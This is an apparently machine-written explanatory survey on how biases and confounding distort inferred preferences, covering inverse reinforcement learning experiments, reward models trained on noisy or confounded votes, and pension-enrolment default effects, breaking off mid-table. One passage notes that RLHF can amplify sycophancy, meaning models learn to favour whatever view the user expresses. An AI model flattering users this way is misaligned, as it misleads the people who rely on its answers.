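These guarantees depend on the annotator's mistakes shrinking over time. An annotator with a fixed preference for long answers might be no more accurate after 10,000 votes, and the regret would keep growing in proportion to the number of votes.

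## Experiments with demonstrators whose biases are known

A theorem covers every demonstrator who meets its assumptions, so its threshold can be much too cautious for a particular one. Researchers can find a more realistic threshold for a particular task by experiment. They give a simulated demonstrator a reward function and a bias of adjustable size, record its choices, and infer the reward with a model that leaves out the bias. Since they chose the reward, they can measure the error in the inference exactly. They repeat this with larger biases and plot the error against the size of the bias. The threshold for a conclusion is the bias at which the error becomes large enough to reverse it.

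Suppose simulated annotators truly score B 0.4 above A, and a researcher gives them a steadily larger bias towards A because A is longer. The fitted gap shifts towards A by exactly the size of the bias, so the conclusion becomes wrong once the bias passes 0.4. The effect of a bias is rarely this simple in a task with many steps, so researchers run simulations. Collecting more votes doesn't remove the error, and the same is true of demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that no number of them removes the error when a demonstrator acts on a slightly wrong reward.

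Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give two reasons for simulating demonstrators rather than recruiting them. First, researchers cannot choose which biases a person has, and people have several at once. Second, nobody has direct access to a person's true reward function. Researchers could ask people what they want, but interpreting the answers would require another assumption about how biases affect what people report.

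A simulation starts with a true reward and shows what an analyst would infer, whereas an analyst with real data starts with the inference and needs to know which other rewards, combined with which biases, could have produced the same choices. To get a breakdown point, the analyst would have to simulate every reward that contradicts the conclusion and find the smallest bias with which any of them reproduces the data, and a curve for one true reward covers only part of that search.

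### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

Early experiments used small artificial worlds. In 2022 Hong and colleagues tested their bound on three grids of 8 by 4 squares. The bound limits the error in the inferred reward by the divergence between the demonstrator and the analyst's model of it. The demonstrator can walk to a goal worth 3, stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, or fall into lava and get nothing. About 30% of its moves go in an unintended direction. The analyst has to infer the value of the goal.

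In one set of runs the demonstrator has an illusion of control: it underestimates how often its moves go wrong. It heads for the goal too readily, and an analyst who assumes the demonstrator knows the risk tends to overestimate what the goal is worth. In another set the demonstrator is myopic and settles for the waypoint, which makes the goal look less valuable than it is. Hong and colleagues calculated exactly how often each demonstrator would visit each square, so the curves contain no sampling error.

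For both biases, the demonstrator diverged further from the model as the bias grew, and the squared error in the goal's value rose less than proportionally to that divergence. With the illusion of control, the error rose fastest on the grid where the divergence also rose fastest, so the divergence predicted the error better than the size of the false belief did. But the false belief is much easier to interpret. Most readers can judge whether someone might expect 10% of their moves to go wrong when the true figure is 30%, but few have a sense of what a divergence of 0.1 means.

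The pattern supports the bound but doesn't show that small biases are harmless. The curve flattens out, so the first small amount of bias adds more error than the same amount added later. Because the analyst considers only values from 1 to 4 for the goal, no bias could lead them to rank it below the waypoint. A more demanding conclusion, such as that the goal is worth at least twice as much as the waypoint, would fail once the estimate fell below 2, a squared error of more than 1. Hong and colleagues describe how the error grows but do not calculate such thresholds.

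Hong and colleagues also used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward is the position of the pad. One simulated pilot misjudges how much sideways acceleration each unit of power gives, and comes down short of the pad. Another is still learning, which they simulated by stopping its training early. They drew ten datasets of 10,000 observations for each setting. The error again rose less than in proportion to the divergence. The actions were continuous, but neither pilot had the adversarial bias that ruins the inference in the negative theorem.

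For the last experiment, ten people played a version of the game with simpler controls. They tended not to allow properly for gravity, and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues pooled the recordings and trained a single policy to imitate the players. They then varied the analyst's model from a near-optimal pilot to this imitation, and the error shrank as the model approached the imitation. Lunar Lander avoids one of the problems that Chan and colleagues raise, because the researchers decide where the pad is and the players know to land on it.

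This is useful evidence that a bias nobody designed can behave like the simulated ones. But because the ten people were pooled into one policy, they amount to one demonstrator, and the result doesn't show how much individuals differ. If 10% of players had a different and more damaging bias, a group of ten would include none of them 35% of the time. The smooth improvement is also partly due to the experiment's design, since the intermediate models are mixtures that move straight towards the imitation, and a model identical to the imitation has no misspecification left. A real model of human behaviour might improve in one respect while staying wrong in another.

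Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, point out that people usually repeat their mistakes. Someone who has taken the longer route to work for four days will probably take it on the fifth, but a Boltzmann model with a fixed reward still predicts the shorter one. In some environments, this model predicted people's actions no better than a random baseline. An analyst who used it to infer the reward would count each repetition as new evidence that the person likes the longer route.

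### When a wrong model is worse than none

A year before Hong and colleagues' work, Chan and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result. They started from the equation that defines optimal behaviour in a sequence of decisions and altered one part at a time. Changing the probabilities gives optimism or an illusion of control, changing the rewards gives loss aversion, and changing the weight on the future gives several forms of myopia. Each bias has a parameter that sets its strength. They tested the biases in a small grid, a simulated motorway, and 20 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions each.

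The experiments measure error by log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the analyst ends up giving to the true reward. The random environments have 64 possible rewards, so an analyst who treats them all as equally likely before seeing any behaviour has a log loss of ln 64, or about 4.16. Good inference brings the loss towards zero, but an analyst who becomes confident in the wrong reward can have a loss far above 4.16.

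When the analyst assumed Boltzmann rationality but the demonstrator had a systematic bias, the inference could be so poor that the analyst would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the prior. In one example on the grid, the demonstrator looks only four steps ahead, so it walks to a small nearby reward and misses a larger one further away. The Boltzmann model can explain this only if the two rewards are not very different.

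A similar calculation for the developer's votes shows how the log loss grows as biased votes accumulate. Suppose the developer considers only two possibilities, that A is better by 0.85 or that B is, and gives each a probability of 50%, so the log loss starts at 0.69. B is truly better, but a bias gives A seven of the first ten votes. The probability of B falls to 3% and the log loss rises to 3.4. After A has won 70 votes out of 100, the log loss is about 34. The estimated gap between the answers is the same after 100 votes as after ten, but the developer is far more certain of it.

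This helps explain why the two sets of experiments seem to disagree. Hong and colleagues measure how far a single estimate is from the truth, and they limit the range of possible estimates. Chan and colleagues also measure confidence, so they penalise an analyst who is wrong and sure of it. They also test some very strong biases, while Hong and colleagues are mainly reassuring about small ones. For a breakdown point, the estimate's distance from the truth matters more than the analyst's confidence, because the developer's conclusion is wrong whenever the sign is wrong. Confidence matters when the developer combines the votes with other evidence or decides whether to collect more.

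When the analyst knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength, inference was often much better than under Boltzmann rationality. The analyst did not always need the exact type either. In one test, the simulated demonstrator counted all rewards equally up to a fixed number of steps and ignored everything later, while the analyst assumed that the demonstrator discounted each step by a constant factor. This still worked better than ignoring the myopia. Chan and colleagues do not claim that knowing the type is always enough, and most of their tests used tiny environments in which the demonstrator had only one bias.

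They also found that a biased demonstrator can be more informative than a rational one if the analyst's model is correct. On the simulated motorway, each driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in the weight given to speed. Far-sighted drivers merged between two cars whatever their reward, so watching them reduced the log loss only from 1.386 to 1.383. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Watching them reduced the log loss to 0.69, the same as narrowing four possibilities to two.

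Errors in the inferred preferences therefore depend on the difference between the demonstrator and the analyst's model, so the size of the bias alone is a poor sensitivity parameter. Even severe myopia in a driver causes no error if the analyst has modelled it correctly, but slight myopia can cause some if the analyst has assumed perfect foresight.

### Votes from people with different objectives

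Later experiments moved from robots and grids to language models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out the conditions under which votes on one set of answers predict how people would vote on others. Besides the two conditions on which people see which pairs, they assume consistency, which means that the recorded vote is the one the annotator would cast if assigned that pair. Since no dataset contains every possible text, they also assume latent sufficiency, which means that a limited set of features, such as topic, tone and accuracy, determines the reward, and latent positivity, which means that every combination of these features can appear. Under these assumptions, the average vote on a new pair equals the average vote on pairs with the same features.

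None of these assumptions requires annotators to be rational. Someone who always votes for the longer answer can satisfy all of them, and the method will correctly predict that person's votes. The method measures sensitivity to who votes on what, a form of ordinary confounding.

The first experiment varies the correlation between two features of answers in UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The true reward is one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, and the model receives only the texts and the resulting votes.

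| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on pairs where the features conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Two answers conflict when one is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. Only conflicting pairs show how much each feature matters, and they become rarer as the correlation between the two features rises. If the differences between answers follow a bell curve, conflicts make up 50% of pairs at a correlation of zero, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the problem also arises outside extreme cases. More votes would help, because some conflicts remain even at 0.9.

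The second experiment uses HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators judged answers to ordinary requests by helpfulness, and answers to attempts to elicit harmful behaviour by harmlessness. An expanded version by Siththaranjan and colleagues adds synthetic votes for the missing combinations, so that each pair of answers has a vote for both objectives. This let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary ρ, the share of training examples in which the objective matches the type of prompt. The objective is unrelated to the prompt type at ρ = 0.5, as in a randomised experiment, and always matches it at ρ = 1, as in the original data.

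They trained three reward models on 30,000 examples for each value of ρ, using text representations from the language model Llama-3-8B. The Base model takes the objective as an extra input. The Multihead model builds a shared representation of the text, then scores it with a separate component for each objective. The Adversarial model adds a network that predicts the objective from that representation, and training changes the representation to make this prediction harder. This is meant to stop the model from using the type of prompt as a substitute for the features people care about.

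| ρ | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Base, matched | Multihead, matched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
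| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

In the mismatched tests, the model must predict, for example, which answer to a harmful request someone would choose if they cared only about helpfulness. Suppose a developer needs at least 60% accuracy on such cases. The Base model meets this standard only at ρ = 0.5. By interpolation, the Multihead model falls below it at a ρ of about 0.73 and the Adversarial model at about 0.85. These are breakdown points for a conclusion about the whole reward model, so they do not show which individual preferences the model gets wrong.

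Accuracy on the matched cases rises as the confounding gets worse. A developer who tested only on data like the training set would therefore see the model improve while its accuracy on mismatched cases fell. At ρ = 1 all three designs do little better than chance on mismatched cases, and the Adversarial model does worst. It gains 5.4 percentage points when 10% of the training examples are mismatched, more than half of the gain from full randomisation. Collecting a few thousand votes on deliberately mismatched prompts could thus help more than a better architecture.

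The experiment makes the problem easier than usual because all three models are given each annotator's objective, which developers often don't know. The mismatched votes are also synthetic, so they may differ from how people with those objectives would vote.

### Adding errors to votes about chatbots

Developers have also simulated biased voters directly. *B-Pref* (2021), an early example from robotics, used simulated teachers to compare two clips of behaviour. Researchers could make the teachers noisy, have them give extra weight to the end of each clip, or reverse a chosen share of their votes. Several experiments from 2026 do something similar with language models.

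*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swaps between 0% and 50% of the votes in HH-RLHF and trains reward models on the resulting data. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved at 16.3% swapped votes for a model with 86 million parameters, and at 32.6% for one with 2 billion. Accuracy was much less sensitive to the swaps. This fits the Bradley–Terry algebra, in which random errors shrink a preference without reversing it.

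Random noise in the votes can produce a systematic bias in a trained reward model even if the annotators have none, an effect the algebra misses. When half of the votes were swapped, so that they contained no information, the correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 to 0.39, although one would expect the scores to be random. The network evidently has some tendency to score by length, which shows up when it can't learn anything from the votes.

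Systematic errors are not always harmful. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded votes, where annotators say how much better one answer is than the other. Shifting the grades systematically hardly changed the results on two benchmarks, while random errors gradually lowered them. A shift probably does little harm if it is unrelated to the content of the answers, because it gives the model no particular feature to favour.

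Errors do harm when they correlate with something the analyst cares about, and overall accuracy does not reveal this correlation. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates one annotator who makes random errors and is right 85% of the time, and another who is right 93.8% of the time but misses 3% of positive cases in one group and 30% in the other. Suppose 20% of cases are positive in both groups. The first annotator would report 29% in each group, which is too high but correctly shows no difference. The second would report 19.4% and 14%, so an analyst who chose the more accurate annotator would wrongly conclude that the groups differ.

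Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, come closest to plotting a standard curve of error against bias for preference votes. They study an AI "teacher" that votes in place of people. The true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, and the teacher's weights differ from the true ones by a fixed direction multiplied by μ, which runs from 0 to 1. Frankel and colleagues train reward models on 50 human votes and 5,000 teacher votes, then plot the models' accuracy against μ, separately for pairs with large and small differences in reward.

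Suppose the true weights and the bias both have length 1 and are at right angles, and the features vary equally in all directions. At μ = 1, the teacher's weights are 45 degrees from the true ones, so the teacher votes wrongly on 45/180 = 25% of pairs. These errors fall disproportionately on close pairs, because a fixed bias can outweigh a small difference in reward more easily than a large one. The average accuracy of 75% is therefore a poor guide to whether any given preference would survive, since that also depends on the size of the difference in reward.

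Frankel and colleagues also tried AI teachers with real biases, which disagreed with people mostly over style, such as length and formatting. A reward model trained only on human votes, which covered 5% of the data, was 66% accurate. Simply adding the votes of a teacher that agreed with people 82% of the time raised accuracy to 71%. With teachers at 74%, 66% and 50% agreement, accuracy was 68%, 64% and 55%. Interpolating between these results suggests that the extra votes stop helping when agreement falls to about 70%, so a developer should leave out the votes of a teacher below that level.

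The method Frankel and colleagues propose adjusts the weight on the teacher's votes during training, and it beat human votes alone with every teacher. It did better with the teacher at 74% agreement than with the one at 82%, and it gained 5 percentage points even from a teacher with random weights. Agreement with people evidently isn't the only thing that matters, and some of the gain may not come from the teacher's judgement. The 70% threshold is thus specific to one dataset, one way of combining votes and four teachers.

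### Biases outside the experiments

These curves all depend on which biases the researchers chose. Chan and colleagues covered a wide range by altering each part of one equation, but a bias that doesn't correspond to any part of that equation has no curve. The stress that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe may be one example. It might carry over from other work, such as labelling harmful content, but most public evidence on it comes from content moderation, so a researcher simulating its effect on preference votes would have to guess its size.

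Flattery is better documented but hard to represent with a single parameter. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes annotators who favour whatever view the user has expressed. Because users disagree, this bias can push votes in opposite directions on the same topic, and a simulation that added a constant bonus to one side would miss it. The paper conjectures that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

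Varying one bias at a time can also give false reassurance, as a single breakdown point can. Pulls of 0.5 from length and 0.5 from screen position would together reverse the developer's 0.85 preference for A, though neither would alone. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated features, so correcting for one can shift the problem to another. It cites work in which two methods of reducing the influence of length also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people do want a longer answer.

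Simulated teachers can also differ from people in ways nobody intended. *Preference Transformer* (2023) compared scripted teachers with human ones on robotics tasks. On some easy tasks, existing methods did better with the scripted teachers, and the paper warns that results from such teachers can mislead. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) tries to avoid specifying biases by learning from examples how behaviour relates to reward. But the training examples have to include the correct rewards, which, for real people, are what the analyst is trying to find out.

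## Choices that change with the default: retirement plan enrolment

If people choose differently when only the default has changed, at least some of them are not choosing what they prefer. Until April 1998, new employees at a large American health care and insurance firm had to opt in to its 401(k) plan, a pension savings account run through the employer, and 49.1% enrolled. The firm then began enrolling all new employees who didn't opt out, and 85.9% took part. Under both defaults, the firm added 50 cents to each dollar an employee contributed, up to 6% of salary, and employees kept this match if they stayed for two years.

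An analyst who read preferences straight from these choices would conclude from the first group that a slight majority didn't want the plan, and from the second that a large majority did. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, treat this conflict as a sample selection problem. Some employees would make the same choice under either default, and their choices show what they want. The rest follow the default, so their preferences are missing from the data, like those of people who don't answer a survey. Goldin and Reck's analysis is the closest worked precedent for a sensitivity analysis of inferred preferences. The formulas and figures below come from their 2018 working paper of the same name.

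### What consistent employees prefer

Goldin and Reck call the default a frame, meaning a feature of the decision that can change what people choose but not what they prefer. They make four assumptions:

- **Frame separability:** an employee's preference doesn't depend on the default.
- **Frame exogeneity:** the default an employee faces is unrelated to how that employee would choose under either one.
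- **The consistency principle:** an employee who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers that choice.
- **Frame monotonicity:** nobody would enrol when they have to opt in but leave when they have to opt out.

Separability would fail if employees took the default as advice from the firm. Goldin and Reck think this is unlikely, because employees whom the firm had not enrolled automatically did not move towards the default contribution rate. Exogeneity is plausible because employees hired before and after the change had similar characteristics. Monotonicity would be false if enrolment had fallen in any group after the change, but it rose in every group they could observe. This is a weak test, because enrolment could easily rise by 37 percentage points even if a few people moved the other way.

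If all four assumptions hold, only consistent employees ever go against the default. The 49.1% who enrolled when they had to opt in are therefore the consistent employees who want the plan. The 14.1% who left when they had to opt out are the consistent employees who don't. The two groups of new employees are comparable, so the shares can be added, and 63.2% of employees are consistent. Writing Y₀ for the enrolment rate under opt-in and Y₁ for the rate under opt-out, the share of consistent employees who prefer enrolment is

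$$P_C = \frac{Y_0}{Y_0 + 1 - Y_1} = \frac{0.491}{0.632} = 77.7\%$$

with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. The calculation doesn't require the analyst to see anyone choose twice, or to know which employees are consistent.

### The employees who follow the default

The other 36.8% follow the default, and the firm's records contain nothing about what they want. Whether they resemble the consistent employees depends on a covariance. Let Y\* be 1 for an employee who prefers enrolment and 0 otherwise, let C be 1 for a consistent employee and 0 otherwise, and let c be the consistent share. The covariance of Y\* and C is the share of employees who are consistent and prefer enrolment, cP_C, minus the product of the two overall shares, cP. Rearranging gives the share of all employees who prefer enrolment:

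$$P = P_C - \frac{\mathrm{cov}(Y^*, C)}{c}$$

If consistency is unrelated to preference, the covariance is zero and 77.7% of all employees want the plan. If people who want the plan are also more likely to be consistent, 77.7% is too high. Psychological theories of why people follow defaults affect this estimate only through what they imply about the covariance.

Goldin and Reck found signs that the covariance is positive. They grouped employees by pay, age, sex and race, and found that in groups where a larger share of employees were consistent, a larger share of the consistent employees preferred enrolment. Pay accounts for much of this pattern. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. In a randomised Dutch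 survey experiment, *Different defaults affect different groups differently* also found that sensitivity to a default varies with people's circumstances. A default of suspending pension contributions mostly changed the choices of people with low incomes and high pension entitlements, who may have had good reasons to suspend them.

Goldin and Reck use two methods to estimate what the default-followers want. One assumes that consistent and inconsistent employees with the same pay, age, sex and race have the same preferences on average. The other assumes that employees override the default only when the benefit exceeds the effort. Employees in the same demographic group face the same effort in this model, and the benefits of enrolment follow a bell curve, so those who follow the default are the ones who care least. The results depend on how much the analyst is willing to assume:

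| Assumptions | Default-followers who prefer enrolment | All employees who prefer enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| The first three only | 0–100% | 35.0–100% |
| All four | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| All four, with a covariance of zero or more | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| All four, with a covariance of zero | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| All four, with equal preferences within demographic groups | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| All four, with the model of effort | 56.1% | 69.2% |

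Without monotonicity, the lower limit drops to 35.0%, although almost half of employees enrolled even when they had to opt in. More generally, most people can choose one option under both defaults even though most prefer the other. Suppose 60% of people enrol under opt-in and 70% under opt-out. This could happen if 30% always enrol, 40% follow the default and 30% do the opposite of the default. If only those who always enrol want the plan, the other 70% would rather not have it.

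### A breakdown point for the majority

Goldin and Reck report ranges and estimates rather than breakdown points, but simple arithmetic with their working-paper figures gives one. Take the conclusion that a majority of employees prefer enrolment. With all four assumptions, if a share q of the default-followers want the plan, the share of all employees who want it is 0.491 + 0.368q. This exceeds one half when

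$$q > \frac{0.009}{0.368} = 0.024$$

so the conclusion fails only if fewer than about 2.4% of default-followers prefer enrolment. Allowing for sampling error raises the threshold to about 6%, if the opt-in rate is at the lower end of its 95% confidence interval and the opt-out rate is unchanged. Both are far below the estimates of 56.1% and 70.9%. In terms of the covariance, the majority disappears at 0.175, whereas the two estimates imply covariances of about 0.05 and 0.02.

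The conclusion is robust mainly because it is modest, as 49.1% of employees enrolled without being defaulted into the plan. For at least 60% of employees to want the plan, 30% of default-followers must want it, and for at least 75%, that share rises to 70%. The comparison within demographic groups gives an estimate of almost exactly 70%, but the estimate from the model of effort is well below that.

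Frame monotonicity can fail too. Suppose a share d of employees defy the frame, enrolling only when they have to opt in. Half of them, on average, turn up among those who enrol under opt-in and half among those who leave under opt-out, so the formula for consistent employees wrongly counts them as consistent. Removing them leaves 0.491 − d of employees who are consistent and want the plan, and raises the inconsistent share to 0.368 + 2d. The threshold becomes

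$$q = \frac{0.009 + d}{0.368 + 2d}$$

where q now covers everyone whose choice depends on the default, whether they follow it or defy it. This is a breakdown frontier, like the one for wrong answers and non-response in the vaccination survey.

| Employees who defy the default (d) | Employees whose choice depends on the default | Share of them who must prefer enrolment for a majority |
|---|---|---|
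| 0% | 36.8% | 2.4% |
| 2% | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| 5% | 46.8% | 12.6% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 19.2% |
| 14.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |

The table stops at 14.1% because only 14.1% of employees left the plan under opt-out, and every defier would have been among them. At that extreme, everyone who opted out would have enrolled if the firm had made enrolment harder, which is implausible. Even then, a majority of employees would still want the plan if about a quarter of the inconsistent employees do. The frontier measures how many employees' choices might be mistaken but not how much each mistake costs, unlike the cost-based indices that economists apply to consumer choices.

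Data on the same people under both defaults would limit d directly. *Opt-in or Opt-out?* (Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter, 2026) has such data for Germans in "mini-jobs", very low-paid work in which joining the public pension scheme is optional. In 2013 the government switched the default for new mini-jobs from non-enrolment to enrolment. Among workers who started jobs under both rules, 17% followed the default each time and 63% never enrolled. Defiers are therefore at most the remaining 20%, which also includes everyone who enrolled both times. Even a worker who appears to defy the default may have changed their mind because their circumstances changed between jobs.

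### Biases that both defaults share

The frontier relaxes monotonicity but still relies on the consistency principle. If a bias affects people's choices in the same way under both defaults, those choices look consistent and the formula treats them as preferences. Goldin and Reck's example is present bias, the same kind of myopia as in the donut shop. An employee who wants to save for retirement but can't resist the extra take-home pay may decline to enrol under opt-in and leave the plan under opt-out. We can't distinguish this person from someone who doesn't want the plan by looking at enrolment rates.

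Present bias undermines the principle only when it affects the active choice. If employees merely put off the paperwork, and choose well when they do it, they follow the default for a while but their active choices still reveal what they want.

Such a bias needs its own parameter. Let m be the share of all employees who would enrol under either default but would prefer not to, minus the share who would stay out under either default but would prefer to enrol. The breakdown frontier then becomes

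$$q = \frac{0.009 + d + m}{0.368 + 2d}$$

Present bias keeps people out of the plan, which makes m negative, and a negative m strengthens the conclusion that a majority wants to enrol. With no defiers, the threshold reaches zero at m = −0.9%. So if just 6% of the employees who consistently declined did so because of present bias, and nobody had the opposite bias, a majority would still want to enrol even if no default-follower did.

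Only a bias towards enrolment would threaten the majority. Employees might overestimate how long they will stay, and so count on a match that they will lose. Choi, Laibson and colleagues studied nine 401(k) plans in *Smaller than We Thought?* and found that employees often leave before they have earned the full right to the match. That doesn't show that enrolling was a mistake, since employees keep their own contributions and may have had good reason to expect to stay. If 5% of all employees enrolled by mistake under both defaults, the threshold would rise from 2.4% to 16%, and if 10% did, it would rise to 30%. With the model of effort's figure of 56.1% for the default-followers, that share would have to reach about 20% to remove the majority, so two in five of the employees who consistently enrolled would have to be wrong about what they want.

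Some people think that employees who merely follow a default have no preference worth counting. On that view, the relevant figure is the 77.7% majority among consistent employees, and q drops out of the calculation. Defiers can't overturn this majority either, because removing them raises the percentage. With no defiers, the majority disappears only at m = 17.5%, so the conclusion depends entirely on the consistency principle.

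Present bias is a more serious threat to conclusions about some smaller groups. Goldin and Reck estimate that most consistent employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000 preferred not to enrol. They suggest that this may be rational, because many of these employees would leave before earning the right to the match. Across demographic groups, the estimated preference for enrolment closely follows the share of employees still at the firm after two years (R² above 90%). This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out present bias, since young and poorly paid employees might change jobs more often and also find it harder to save.

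The German workers show how much the result depends on the direction of the bias. About 6% enrolled under opt-in, and automatic enrolment raised this by 23 percentage points in the first month. Under Goldin and Reck's four assumptions, these figures imply that between 6% and 29% of workers prefer enrolment. Without monotonicity the upper limit is 35%, the sum of the two enrolment rates, so neither default-followers nor defiers can overturn the conclusion that most of these workers would rather not enrol. Present bias could, but even if every default-follower wanted to enrol, about 30% of the workers who consistently declined would also have to prefer enrolment. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues give a reason to doubt that so many did, as 51% of the workers in their survey were short of cash and the scheme usually offers them a low return.

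They also found that about a quarter of workers were wrong about whether they were enrolled, and that the default had almost twice as large an effect on this group. Workers who don't know they are enrolled are unlikely to have chosen it.

### Trusting only unambiguous choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank options without guessing what the default-followers want. A person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available, whatever the default, the wording or the time of the decision. The analyst ranks x above y only in that case, and leaves them unranked if the person's choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this rule never produces a cycle, in which someone is better off with x than y, y than z, and z than x. They also prove that no rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice the person made.

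If nobody defies the default, 49.1% of the firm's employees unambiguously choose enrolment, 14.1% unambiguously choose to stay out, and the other 36.8% can't be classified under the rule. The claim that a majority is better off enrolled then narrowly fails, although employees with a clear ranking favour enrolment by more than three to one. Goldin and Reck object that the rule is no help in choosing a default, because the people it can't classify are the ones whose behaviour the default changes. They add that analysts usually see each person under only one frame, and so can't tell whose choices conflict.

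Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices that are poor evidence of a person's interests, such as those made when somebody was confused or manipulated. For the pension plan, the result depends on which choices are discarded. An analyst who discards the opt-out choices, because employees may not have noticed they were enrolled, concludes that 49.1% want the plan. An analyst who discards the opt-in choices, because employees may have put off filling in the form, concludes that 85.9% do. The analyst needs a reason from outside the choices to prefer one set to the other. Bernheim and Rangel make the same point about a person who picks one option in advance and another when the moment comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice and others the later one, and "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy".

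The rule also respects any choice that people make in every situation the analyst counts. An employee who gives in to temptation under both defaults therefore unambiguously chooses to stay out, and ranking only unambiguous choices doesn't reduce m. Bernheim and Rangel wouldn't call this an error, because they treat choices themselves as the standard of welfare rather than as evidence of an underlying preference.

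### Data that narrow the range

Better data can replace some of the assumptions about people who follow the default. Goldin and Reck propose a decision-quality instrument, something that changes how likely people are to follow the default without changing what they prefer. Examples include time pressure, a simpler form, and having to remember a ten-digit number while choosing. It works like an instrumental variable in causal inference, but it shifts how well people choose rather than which treatment they get.

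One illustration uses invented data on whether customers let a company use their personal information. Under ordinary conditions, 40% agree when they must opt in and 65% when they must opt out. Under better conditions, the figures are 45% and 50%.

| | Ordinary conditions | Better conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent customers | 75% | 95% |
| Consistent customers who prefer to share | 53% | 47% |
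| All customers who prefer to share | 40–65% | 45–50% |

The better conditions make another 20% of customers consistent. The proportion who are consistent and want to share their data rises by only 5 points, so just a quarter of the newly consistent customers want to share. Under ordinary conditions, 53% of consistent customers wanted to share, so an analyst might have guessed that a majority of all customers did. The instrument shows that at most half of all customers want to share, without any assumption about the 5% who still follow the default.

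This works only if the better conditions make no one less consistent and leave preferences unchanged. A shorter form probably leaves preferences unchanged. Financial counselling, which Goldin and Reck also suggest for the pension plan, might not, because a counsellor could change what an employee wants as well as help them act on it. Goldin and Reck's 2018 *Online Appendix* also warns that when an instrument affects few people, the estimate is imprecise and can be badly biased in small samples. If some people remain inconsistent, the analyst can extrapolate from the trend. In the privacy example, the share of consistent customers who prefer to share falls from 53% to 47% as consistency rises from 75% to 95%, and a straight line extended to 100% gives about 46%.

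Response times, which can help with noisy choices, can also help here. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, rely on the same link between speed and strength of feeling, and assume that the two defaults pull an undecided person equally hard in opposite directions. Someone who is truly indifferent then takes the same time, t\*, to accept either default. Suppose the choice is whether to be vaccinated. Let D(t) be the share of people who have declined by time t when declining is the default, and V(t) the share who have accepted by time t when accepting is the default. People who truly prefer to decline do so before t\* in the first case, and in the second they have not accepted by t\*. The true share who prefer to decline is therefore the value at which

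$$D(t^*) = 1 - V(t^*)$$

As t increases, the left side rises and the right side falls, so they meet at a single value. This value always lies between the shares of people who decline under the two defaults.

Benkert and colleagues tested this on an earlier experiment in which about 600 people said whether they would get a COVID-19 vaccine. The experimenters randomly assigned each person to an opt-in default, an opt-out default or a neutral question, and 34.2%, 30.3% and 33.5% declined, respectively. Using response times from only the two default groups, Benkert and colleagues predicted that 33.8% would decline when asked the neutral question. Averaging the two groups gave 32.3%, and Goldin and Reck's formula for consistent people gave 31.5%. If the neutral answers show true preferences, about 82% of the people who followed the default preferred to decline, so the formula for consistent people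 was a poor approximation when applied to everyone.

The test is encouraging but small. With roughly 200 people in each group, each share has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst predictions. When Benkert and colleagues resampled the two default groups 5,000 times, response times gave the closest prediction in 56.7% of the samples. This result leaves out sampling error in the neutral benchmark, which they kept fixed at 33.5%. They also used Goldin and Reck's formula without the adjustment for personal characteristics that Goldin and Reck recommend.

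Using response times also requires assumptions that could fail. A person may answer slowly because the question is confusing rather than because the options are close, and one default may influence choices more than the other. Benkert and colleagues show how to use the time a person takes on other questions to adjust for their general speed. To apply the method to a pension plan, the firm would need an online form, rather than a paper one, to record how long employees spent on the decision. Because the method estimates what people would choose without a default, an employee who quickly gives in to temptation would still count as strongly preferring to stay out.

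## Measures of irrationality in consumer choice data

Economists can also detect inconsistent choices without changing a default, by comparing what people buy at different prices. Revealed preference analysis treats a purchase as evidence that the buyer likes it at least as much as anything else they could have afforded. Two purchases can then imply contradictory preferences, and economists have developed several indices to measure how serious the contradictions are.

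### Two shopping trips

Suppose a shopper has $10 a week to spend on fruit. The numbers below are scaled up from an example in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2022).

| | Apple | Banana | What she buys for $10 | Cost of the other week's fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
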